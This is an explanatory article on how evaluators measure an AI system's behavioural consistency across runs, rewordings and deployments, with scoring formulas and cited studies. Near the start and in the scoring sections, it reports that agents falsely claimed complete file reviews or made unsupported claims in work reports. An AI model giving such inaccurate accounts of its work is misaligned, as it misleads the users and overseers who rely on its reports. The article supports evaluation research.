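# Measuring how consistently an AI system behaves across prompts and deployments

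## What graded consistency means for an AI system

Graded consistency is the degree to which an AI system behaves the same way where it should. Evaluators place the system on a scale rather than labeling it consistent or inconsistent, so they can tell whether a new version is more or less consistent than the old one. Some variation is welcome and doesn't count against the system. For example, a user who asks twice for café names probably wants two different lists.

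An assistant should tell the user when it has left part of a task undone. Users depend on this because few of them check the work line by line, but current systems do it only some of the time. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and logged which files each one opened. In 774 of 1,140 attempts, the model missed at least one file. It admitted this in 152 of those 774 attempts, claimed a complete review in 409 and didn't mention the gap in 213. Reports from ordinary work have similar faults. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, a system reported that its repair would create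 the missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and met the same errors because the new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats on the longer text. The decoder usually samples, meaning that it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. At temperature zero, the decoder always picks the top-scoring token.

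*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy customer-support system with four possible next moves. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for refusing. Five attempts would all begin with the lookup about one time in ten (0.637⁵ ≈ 0.105). At temperature 0.5, the lookup's probability rises to 0.869, and all five attempts would begin with it about half the time.

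A prompt is the text a model starts from. In a commercial product, the user writes only part of it, because the company running the product usually adds a system prompt before the user's text, with standing instructions about role, tone and limits. An agent is a model working in a loop. Some of its output is commands, such as one to open a file. The software around the model, called the harness, runs each command and returns the result, and the model continues from there. A deployment is a model offered in one product or service, with that product's instructions, tools, settings and users. One model can have dozens of deployments.

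Small differences can grow in an agent's loop. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a different token in a chat may only change the phrasing. In an agent, it can change the command, which then returns a different result that every later step builds on.

### Why perfect consistency is out of reach

Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness of sampling, but an AI system can still give different outputs for the same prompt. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits of the sum. That order depends on how many users' requests the server processes together in a batch. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores on a busy server than on a quiet one, which can change the output when two tokens are almost tied.

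Horace He measured the effect in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. He gave one open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When he used arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines are slower; in a speed test on a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. Whoever runs the server can therefore get exact repetition by accepting slower output, an option that customers of a hosted service usually don't have.

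The Feynman texts first differ in a harmless choice of words, but variation between runs can also affect whether an answer is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests at temperature zero under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9%, and the variation nearly disappeared when the computation used 32-bit numbers instead of a 16-bit format. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also cites temperature-zero variation in final answers and generated code.

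More careful arithmetic does not remove the effects of wording, because a reworded prompt is a different input. *The Wording Effect* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed benchmark accuracy by tens of points. The effect varies, however. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 prompts that forced a choice, for instance between a watercolour and a dog in a raincoat, both out in the rain. It kept only paraphrases that passed checks for equal meaning, and four models showed no statistically reliable shift on those. Evaluators therefore have to measure how wording affects the behaviour in question rather than assume that it does.

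Conflicting instructions also cause variation. For example, the system prompt might ask for replies under fifty words while the user asks for a full account of what remains undone. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines how eight models handle such conflicts over format, vocabulary and style. Some tended to follow the system prompt and some the user, while for others the source of an instruction made no difference. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, gathers evidence that outputs become less stable as guidelines multiply or conflict, and even when the same instructions are reordered. Some of a model's apparent inconsistency therefore comes from how its instructions were written.

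An agent's behavior also depends on what its tools return. Web pages change and databases time out, so repeating the prompt repeats the experiment only if the evaluator keeps the tools' outputs fixed too.

### From fill-in-the-blank questions to agents' actions

In an influential early study of factual consistency, *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) defined consistency as the invariance of a model's behaviour when its input changes in form but keeps its meaning. They tested this with fill-in-the-blank sentences. A model that completes "Seinfeld originally aired on ..." with NBC should complete "Seinfeld premiered on ..." the same way, whether or not the answer is right, since they scored correctness separately. Their collection, ParaRel, held 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations such as birthplace or employer, and for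 each fact they counted how many pairs of patterns drew the same answer. The models chose from a restricted list of candidates and only the top-ranked answer counted, so sampling did not affect the results. Even under these easy conditions, the most consistent of the seven models, BERT-large, gave matching answers for only 61.1% of pairs. The figure was 65.2% for facts that it got right under at least one wording and 48.1% for the rest. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for a relation scored 100% on consistency and 23.1% on accuracy, so a high consistency score does not by itself show that a model is accurate.

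*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) applied the method to multilingual models. As models became agents, researchers turned from the consistency of answers to the consistency of actions. In 2024 Yao and colleagues used a measure called pass^k, which counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all k attempts at it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separately scored whether the outcome repeats, whether the sequence of actions repeats, and whether performance holds up when the instruction is reworded. They ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it. Outcomes repeated poorly across the models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each attempt, but in a different order.

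### Runs, contexts and scores

For the assistant that should admit when its work is unfinished, a run is one execution, from receiving the task to sending the final message. The feature under test is that part of the task remains undone. The context is everything else the assistant receives: the wording of the request, the system prompt, any earlier conversation, the tools and the task itself.

The simplest score gives a run 1 if the assistant's closing message discloses unfinished work and 0 if it does not. Runs in which the assistant finished everything are excluded because there was nothing to disclose. If the assistant leaves work unfinished in 20 runs and says so in 15, its disclosure rate in that context is 15/20, or 0.75. This rate does not measure consistency by itself, because an assistant that always discloses and one that never does are equally consistent from run to run, and one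 with a rate of 0.5 is the least consistent.

Results from Smyth and colleagues show why both a system's consistency and the behavior itself matter. Claude Opus 5 left files unopened in 61 runs. It admitted this in 25 of them and falsely claimed a complete review in the other 36. GPT-5.6-luna left files unopened in 78 runs and admitted it in 3. GPT-5.6-luna was far more consistent, but it was also much worse for a user who relies on its reports.

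The figures for Opus 5 pool five different review tasks with 20 runs each, so they also don't show whether the model wavered within every task or disclosed reliably in some tasks and hardly ever in others. In the second case, most of the variation would be between-context variance, meaning that it comes from differences between contexts and not from chance between runs, and a developer could look for the tasks in which the model rarely discloses.

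### Five questions under one name

Researchers and vendors use "consistency" for at least five different comparisons.

| Comparison | What the evaluator changes | Applied to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt repeated (repeatability) | Nothing | Does it disclose the same kind of gap in every run? |
| Same request reworded | The phrasing | Does "go through these files" work as well as "review these files"? |
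| Different tasks | The task | Does it disclose in travel booking as it does in file review? |
| Words against actions | The method: ask first, then observe | Does it disclose as often as it claims to? |
| One deployment against another | The product around the model | Does it disclose in the office assistant as it does in the coding tool? |

A good result on one row is weak evidence about the others. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that had to pick genes from identical laboratory data. Repeating the same prompt gave highly stable lists, but two prompts with nearly the same meaning gave different lists. The two wordings differed slightly in emphasis, as the paper concedes, so part of the shift may be the models following instructions rather than instability.

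A model can respond consistently to reworded prompts and still behave very differently across deployments. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested how models' preferences depend on the setting described to them. Changing the deployment context produced a statistically significant shift in 37% of the comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10%. A vendor who tests ten phrasings inside one product could therefore report high consistency without learning how the model behaves in another product.

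A model can also behave consistently across different tasks but describe its own behaviour inaccurately. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded the habits of 18 models on 23 points, such as when they ask the user a question, as the models carried out 86 everyday tasks. A model's profile remained recognisable when the researchers built it from entirely different tasks. When asked how they typically behave, the models correctly named their most common habit on only about half of the points.

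The reverse can also happen. Suppose an assistant predicts that it will mention unfinished work half the time, and it does so half the time in both the coding tool and the office assistant. Its predictions match its behavior exactly and its deployments agree, but its repeatability is as low as it can be.

### Answers about itself and actions

A system has statement-level consistency when its answers about itself agree with one another, and behavioural consistency when its actions do. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) proposes measuring statement-level consistency by starting many copies of an agent from the same prompt, asking each for its name or role, and counting how many replies fall close to a common description. An assistant could do very well on such a test yet act inconsistently. For example, it might say all 20 times it is asked that it would tell the user about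 unfinished work, but do so in only 12 of 20 unfinished tasks.

There is good reason to expect gaps of this kind. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of just 0.09 between models' descriptions of their own traits and human ratings of their behaviour. The ratings were reliable enough to have shown a far stronger correlation if there were one. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that models may be describing AI assistants in general, because other models' self-descriptions predicted a given model's behaviour better than its own did (0.35 against 0.24 on the paper's scale). Such descriptions could agree closely with one another and still reveal little about the particular system that gave them.

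The assistant's closing message counts as one of its actions, even though it is text, because it is part of the work delivered. An evaluator can check it against the log of files opened. To check a statement the assistant makes about itself, such as "I always mention what I leave out", the evaluator needs a series of runs.

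## Deciding what should stay the same and choosing the test prompts

The claim "The assistant behaves consistently" is too vague to test, but an evaluator can restate it as a rule: in situations of kind X, the system does Y, whatever Z is. X is the kind of situation that calls for the behaviour, Y is the behaviour, and Z is everything that should make no difference.

For the running example, the rule could be that when the assistant stops with part of the task undone (X), its closing message tells the user which part (Y), whatever the wording of the request, the order of the files, the language or the unrelated details (Z). Two people who read the same log should reach the same verdict, so the evaluator has to settle the borderline cases. For example, the evaluator has to decide whether "I focused on the main files" tells the user which files the assistant skipped, and whether the assistant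 has finished a file if it read only the first page. Evaluators should write down these decisions before they see any results, because afterwards it is easy to pick the interpretation that gives the better score.

Some changes to the prompt should change the behaviour. If a user asks for no status reports, the assistant should leave out its usual notice. A developer could instead require the assistant to always mention a serious gap, but either way the rule has to cover this case.

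| Change to the prompt | What should happen to the notice |
|---|---|
| "Review these files" becomes "go through these files" | Stays |
| The files come in a different order | Stays |
| The user writes in German | Stays, in German |
| The user mentions a delayed train | Stays |
| The user asks for no status reports | Disappears |
| The user says that two files are optional | Disappears if only those two remain unread |
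| The user asks for a list of every unread file | Becomes a full list |

### Testing both kinds of change

Suppose an assistant ends every message with "Some parts of this task may be incomplete." Rewording or reordering the prompt doesn't remove that sentence, so a test that makes only irrelevant changes would give the assistant a perfect score for consistency. But the sentence tells the user nothing, and it appears even when the user has asked for no status reports. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their own test has this weakness, since a model that gives generic, template-like answers would look perfectly stable.

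In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method that covers both kinds of change. Its invariance tests make changes that should leave the answer the same, and its directional expectation tests make changes that should alter the answer in a particular way (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). The idea comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where the tester checks whether the outputs before and after a change are related as expected, without comparing either to a correct answer (*Test It Before You Trust It*, 2025).

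*Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data* (2026) uses a stricter score, which gives a model credit only if it gets both members of a pair right. For the assistant, a pair could be the same unfinished task with an ordinary request and with a request for no status reports. Over 20 pairs, an assistant that always discloses that the task is unfinished gets all 20 ordinary requests right and the other 20 wrong, so it scores 0. An assistant that discloses in 16 of the ordinary cases and stays silent in 18 of the others gets between 14 and 16 pairs right, depending on whether its errors fall in the same pairs.

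Both runs in a pair have to end with some work unfinished. The evaluator can force this by including a file that won't open, but the result then covers only work the assistant could not do. An assistant may reliably report a broken file and still not mention files it chose to skip.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tests both kinds of change on AI judges, which are models that rate whether prompts or replies are safe. Irrelevant context barely affected most judges. Relevant context helped them consistently on one collection of prompts and had no significant effect on another. Without the relevant changes, the evaluators could not have told whether a judge was ignoring only distractions or all context.

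### When different answers are welcome

Jared Moore, a doctoral candidate in computer science, says in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), "Often, we don't want perfect consistency." He would rather have models represent a range of ideas than always express the same position.

In an early large study of the subject, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and four languages. Their measure of inconsistency was 0 for identical answers and about 0.46 for a complete reversal between two options.

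The larger models were about as consistent as the study's 165 human participants, or more so. Across related questions, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and people averaged 0.29, where lower scores mean more consistent answers. However, Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, so its average describes neither topic well.

A score of 0.4 on related questions may be reasonable, because a person can oppose euthanasia morally without wanting it banned. Opposite answers to two paraphrases of the same question are harder to defend. If a developer wants a range of views, the rule can require the system to present the main positions (Y) on contested questions (X), whatever the wording (Z). The evaluator then checks whether the range stays the same, but the system can vary which position it puts first.

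### How an ambiguous rule looks like inconsistency

Suppose a rule requires an assistant to disclose unfinished work but doesn't say whether this applies when a user writes "keep it short". An evaluator tests ten prompts, four of which contain that phrase. The assistant discloses its unfinished work in one of those four cases and in all six of the others. If the rule still applies when users ask for brevity, the assistant was right in 7 cases out of 10. If brevity is an exception, the assistant was right in all 10, because the exception allows it to omit the disclosure but doesn't require it to. The same behaviour gets a different score depending only on how the rule treats requests for brevity.

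Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such gaps in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user needs a paragraph for a board meeting that promises, without caveats, a 50% saving on IT costs from moving to the cloud. They scored twelve models' replies from 0 to 6 on how strongly each reply favoured each value. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

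Three AI judges then checked the replies of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. By majority vote, all five replies failed in 9.7% of the requests on which the models disagreed most and in 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues argue that varied replies should make it more likely that at least one complies, so a failure by all five suggests a fault in the specification. Some failures involved conflicting principles, such as assuming good intentions and avoiding harm. But a difficult request could cause both disagreement and failure even under a clear rule, and at least one reply passed in about 90% of the high-disagreement cases. The study also compares different models, so it does not show how much an ambiguous rule makes a single model's replies vary.

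The judges also disagreed about what the specification required. Any two agreed on roughly 70% of replies, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One reply gave a homeschooling parent a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The o3 model judged it compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omissions violated the requirement of factual accuracy. Evaluators can check for this kind of disagreement before a test by having two people separately apply the rule to a few dozen transcripts. Wherever they disagree, the rule probably needs another sentence.

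### Ways to vary a prompt

Once the rule is clear, the evaluator needs prompts that vary Z. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) show how much the type of variation matters. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and had four models from 2024 and 2025 decide who was at fault. They then edited the posts or changed how they asked for the verdict.

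| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| Added persuasion, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Story retold from a set point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

The last figure is the least certain because the models, given no instructions, wrote free-form advice that another model had to sort into verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed on only 66.1% of it. The persuasion figure does not belong in a consistency score, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva recognise, because a narrator who adds "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" has supplied evidence that may reasonably change the verdict.

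Some verdicts would have changed even without an edit. To estimate how many, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original post three times, and in 8.3% of cases the three verdicts were not all the same. They conclude that the 7.5% for small edits is within this background noise. That comparison overstates the noise, because the 8.3% includes any disagreement among three runs, while the 7.5% comes from single runs. For GPT-4.1, small edits changed 7.3% of verdicts, compared with background noise of 3.9%, so small edits probably do have some effect. Any test of rewording needs repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, with disagreements counted the same way for the original and reworded prompts.

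### Checking that two wordings ask the same thing

A paraphrase can change the task by accident. "Have a look at these files" asks for less than "review these files", so an assistant that skims them may have done everything it was asked to do. Moore and colleagues read through the English paraphrases for 657 questions on controversial topics and removed three that had changed the meaning. In one pair, the first question asked whether the government *should* provide a path to citizenship, and the second asked whether doing so was its *responsibility*. The researchers also showed sets of paraphrases to 546 annotators and asked whether all the questions in a set asked the same thing. The annotators rated the sets as equivalent more often than chance, which is only weak evidence that the paraphrases kept the same meaning.

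Checkers need a question that fits the rule. For the assistant, they could ask, "Would these two requests require the same work, and would the same gap need reporting?" They should answer before anyone runs the prompts, or the evaluator may be tempted to discard paraphrases that produce inconsistent results. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit of 100 edited posts, two reviewers agreed that every edit preserved the central conflict, but only 94% passed all five checks, which also covered unintended changes and natural wording.

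Researchers disagree about how much a consistency test should reword a prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) limits its test to typos, line breaks and synonyms, and treats a fully rewritten prompt as a new measuring instrument. That makes sense for an evaluator who controls the prompt and always uses the same one. But an assistant's users write their own requests, so a test of the assistant should include full rewrites and report their results separately from those for typos.

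Another way to avoid the problem is to change only the text around the request. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) keeps the target sentence fixed and adds minimal context that should carry no information. The outputs of every model in the study still changed.

### Question order and conversation history

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues presented a test called PERSIST in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026). They gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models, which rated statements such as "Tends to find fault with others" on a five-point scale. The main tests used 250 random question orders at temperature zero. A model also wrote 100 paraphrases of each question, which two of the researchers checked and improved.

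Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 for the same question, which Tosato and colleagues call substantial instability. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3 (√(0.9 × 0.1)). This much variation might matter little in a chat about hobbies but a great deal if a cutoff between 4 and 5 triggered a decision.

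Reordering the questions in PERSIST made a difference only when the earlier answers stayed in the conversation. If each question starts a new conversation, the model receives the same prompt whatever the order, so the order effect is an effect of conversation history. Keeping the history made the 19 smaller models less consistent and the four largest more consistent. An evaluator of the assistant should therefore shuffle the files within a request, or the tasks within a long conversation, rather than separate conversations.

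### Adding irrelevant detail

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short stories and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. One unpleasant story describes a drunk stranger grabbing "your" sleeve at a train station. The researchers removed extreme events such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from ordinary duties. They placed each story before a choice between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run, and ran every choice with the options in both orders. For 687 scenarios with a clearly better action, the table gives the average probability that the model would choose it.

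| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.55% | 98.07% | 97.91% | 95.81% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.20% | 74.69% | 75.71% | 66.51% |
| Qwen3 4B | 97.98% | 99.05% | 98.79% | 86.09% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.82% | 99.71% | 99.64% | 98.75% |

The headline shift of over 30% was in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The neutral stories show that about 20 of its 30 points came from adding any story at all, and only about 9 from the unpleasant content. Without that control, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of emotion. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, lost about one point.

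Shaw and colleagues warn that moral irrelevance is subjective, and their own prompts illustrate this. The stories address the model as "you", and the question is "Which of the following would you do?" A model could interpret this as a request to predict what a person in a bad mood would do, which would make the story relevant. Qwen3 4B interpreted the question this way in some of its written reasoning.

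Kilov and colleagues reused the 30 stories with eight newer models and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They asked the models to list the morally relevant features of a case, and compared the lists they gave with and without a distraction. The average similarity was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. A model can list the same considerations and still choose differently, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier study. The measure is also coarse. The number of features often changed, and Kilov and colleagues cannot rule out that some of those changes were morally important.

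They also require that a distraction be able to change the behaviour, since otherwise stable behaviour is weak evidence. For the assistant, a remark about the weather is probably too weak a distraction. A long, unrelated conversation before the request would be a harder test and closer to ordinary use.

### Crossing the factors

An evaluator who changes two things at once can't separate their effects. The point-of-view edits in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study have this problem. The original posts were already in the first person, yet retelling them in the first person changed 21.3% of the verdicts, compared with 27.3% when they were retold in the third person. The retellings also removed the forum's vocabulary and framing, which may account for much of the effect.

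Changing one thing at a time avoids this confusion but can miss combinations. A crossed design tests every version of one factor with every version of the others. Suppose the assistant has these disclosure rates:

| | No earlier conversation | Long unrelated conversation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| German | 0.85 | 0.45 |

An evaluator who started from the top-left cell and changed one factor at a time would find a drop of 0.05 for German and 0.10 for the long conversation. If the two drops simply added up, the rate for a long conversation in German would be 0.75, but it is 0.45. The long conversation lowers the rate by 0.10 in English and by 0.40 in German. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another.

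Interactions take many runs to establish. With 20 independent runs in each cell, the difference between the two drops (0.30) has a standard error of about 0.18, so chance could plausibly explain it. With 100 runs per cell, the standard error falls to about 0.08. The analysis should also account for the relationship between answers to variants of the same question. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses a statistical model designed for such data to test the effects of model, dataset and type of prompt change, and several of their interactions.

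Interactions also affect comparisons between models. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a score computed from a model's internal activity and meant to detect whether the model recognises a test. The models' ranking changed with the prompt. Averaging over more prompts can fix this, but averaging over more test items cannot, because every item carries the same prompt's bias.

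The number of runs grows quickly when an evaluator tests every combination of variations. Four wordings, two file orders, two languages and two levels of irrelevant detail make 32 contexts, and adding a version of each with a request for no status reports makes 64. At five runs each, a single task takes 320 runs. An evaluator who can't do that many should usually cut repeats before wordings, while keeping enough repeats of some prompts to measure the background noise.

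## Scoring repeated runs and reworded prompts

Suppose the assistant attempts the same file review five times and leaves a file unread each time, but mentions the unread file in its closing message in only four of the runs. Its consistency score is between 0.20 and 0.80, depending on the formula. The same formulas work for five rewordings of the prompt, each run once, but the score then mixes the effect of the wording with the ordinary variation between runs.

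### Several scores for the same five runs

Modal share is the fraction of runs that give the most common answer, here 4/5 = 0.80. It suits an evaluator who wants to know how often users get the system's usual behaviour.

Pairwise agreement is the fraction of pairs of runs whose answers match. If four of five runs disclose and one stays silent, the four disclosing runs form six matching pairs out of ten, so the score is 0.60. This estimates the chance that two users with the same request get the same behaviour.

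Rabanser and colleagues use a score called outcome consistency, (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed share of runs that show the behaviour. The score is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they split evenly. For the assistant, it is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The score equals one minus the ratio of the observed variance, p̂(1 − p̂) = 0.16, to the largest possible variance, 0.25.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next answer is. To calculate it, the evaluator multiplies each answer's share by the share's base-2 logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign. The disclosing runs contribute 0.8 × 0.32 and the silent run 0.2 × 2.32, for a total of 0.72 bits. The maximum for two possible answers is 1 bit, when both are equally common, so subtracting the entropy from 1 gives a consistency score of 0.28. With m possible answers, the evaluator first divides the entropy by log₂ m to keep the score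 between 0 and 1.

The choice of score matters more when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose the evaluator sorts the closing messages into admissions, silence and false claims of a complete review. A system with three admissions and two silences has a modal share of 0.60, and so does one with three admissions, one silence and one false claim. Pairwise agreement is 0.40 for the first system and 0.30 for the second, because the second system's two other messages also differ from each other. Entropy also differs between the two systems. Outcome consistency can't be used here because it works only for behaviour with two possible results.

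Some researchers report the share of questions on which the runs were not unanimous. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji that belongs to a tweet, five times per tweet at a low temperature. More than half of the tweets got at least one differing answer, while answers to mathematics questions stayed highly consistent. The share of questions without unanimous answers rises quickly with the number of runs. A system that gives its usual answer 95% of the time will give differing answers to about 23% of questions after five runs and about 64% after twenty.

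### Correcting for small samples

Five flips of a fair coin can't split evenly, and 31% of the time they split four to one, as the assistant's runs did. Most consistency scores are therefore too high when there are few runs.

For outcome consistency, the size of the error follows from a short derivation. Let p be the system's true rate of disclosure and K the number of independent runs. The observed rate p̂ averages p over many tests, with a variance of p(1 − p)/K. The quantity 2p̂ − 1 therefore averages 2p − 1, with four times that variance. Since the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, the score averages

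(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

The second term is the bias. A system that discloses half the time has a true score of 0, but its measured score averages 4 × 0.25/5 = 0.20 with five runs and 0.05 with twenty. The score has no bias for a system that always or never discloses, because its runs never vary.

Pairwise agreement has no such bias, because any two separate runs match with probability p² + (1 − p)², however many runs there are. Doubling this probability and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)², so an evaluator can correct outcome consistency by doing the same to the measured pairwise agreement. For the assistant, that gives 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20. Someone who has only the published score can get the same result from (K × score − 1)/(K − 1), which here is (5 × 0.36 − 1)/4.

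| Score | Four of five runs disclose | Average for five coin flips | True value for a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal share | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |
| One minus entropy | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Outcome consistency, corrected | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The corrected score can be negative. A three-to-two split gives −0.20, and the evaluator should keep such values when averaging over tasks. Replacing them with 0 would raise the coin's average to 0.125 and bring back part of the bias.

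Rabanser and colleagues miscalculated this score in an early version of their paper, as they explain on their results page, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. They divided the unbiased estimate of the variance by p̂(1 − p̂), the largest variance that the observed rate allows. With five runs, that ratio is always 1.25 unless the runs are unanimous. One minus 1.25 is negative, and their program set negative scores to 0, so an agent scored 0 on a task if even one of its five runs differed from the rest. Four readers independently reported the problem. The error came from using a denominator that changed with the data, although the page attributes it to the unbiased estimate. Dividing the same estimate, 0.20 in the example, by the fixed maximum of 0.25 gives 0.80, and subtracting that from 1 gives the corrected score of 0.20.

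They now use the plain formula because they want to describe the runs they observed, not estimate an underlying rate. That is reasonable when every system has had five runs, but the formula would favour a system with five runs over one with twenty.

Five runs of a task can miss inconsistency, whatever formula is used to score them. An assistant that discloses 80% of the time will disclose in all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and get a perfect score on that task. A sound estimate therefore needs many tasks, not just more runs of the same ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and an average success rate of 0.48. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, while accounting for the grouping by task gave 0.073, almost three times as large.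 More attempts reduce the noise within each task but not the uncertainty from having sampled only 20 tasks.

### When every attempt has to succeed

*τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Programmers already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate either from a larger number of runs, the evaluator calculates the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that meet the condition. The assistant's five runs form ten possible groups of three. Four of these contain only disclosing runs, so pass^3 is 0.40, and all ten contain at least one, so pass@3 is 1.00.

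A high pass@k is useful when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, for instance by running tests on a program. A user who doesn't know a file is missing can't pick out the honest report, so pass^k is the relevant figure for the assistant.

Milletarì and Kundu explain that estimating pass^3 as 0.8³ = 0.51 gives a value that is too high on average. The calculation is equivalent to drawing groups in which the same run can appear more than once, and repeated draws of a run always have the same result.

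The unbiased estimate can be very noisy for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, which makes pass^8 2.2%, and interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. One more success in the ten trials would have raised the estimate to 20%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0. The estimate is right on average over many tasks or many repetitions, but ten trials of one task are too few to reliably estimate the chance of eight successes in a row.

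Unlike the scores in the table, pass^k measures good behaviour as well as consistency. An assistant that never discloses is perfectly consistent but scores 0. Some evaluators therefore report the gap between pass@k and pass^k, but that gap is 0 whether a system always succeeds or always fails. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash got 26 of 48 tasks right at least once in three attempts (0.542) and 15 right every time (0.312), a gap of 11 tasks. On 18 tasks of another type it never succeeded, so the gap was 0.

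The two measures together can show what training has changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training that rewarded success on business tasks. Its average success rate in banking support rose from 0.479 to 0.624. Across all the tasks, however, the difference between the two versions was no longer significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

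### Agreement by chance

An assistant that discloses in 95% of runs, regardless of the task, will match itself in about 90% of pairs (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for comparing two people's judgements, subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

The evaluator calculates chance agreement from how often each answer occurs overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to that expected by chance, and it can be used with any number of runs, even if some are missing.

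Two assistants that each run 100 tasks twice show the difficulty.

| | Both runs disclose | Neither discloses | Runs differ | Agreement | Kappa |
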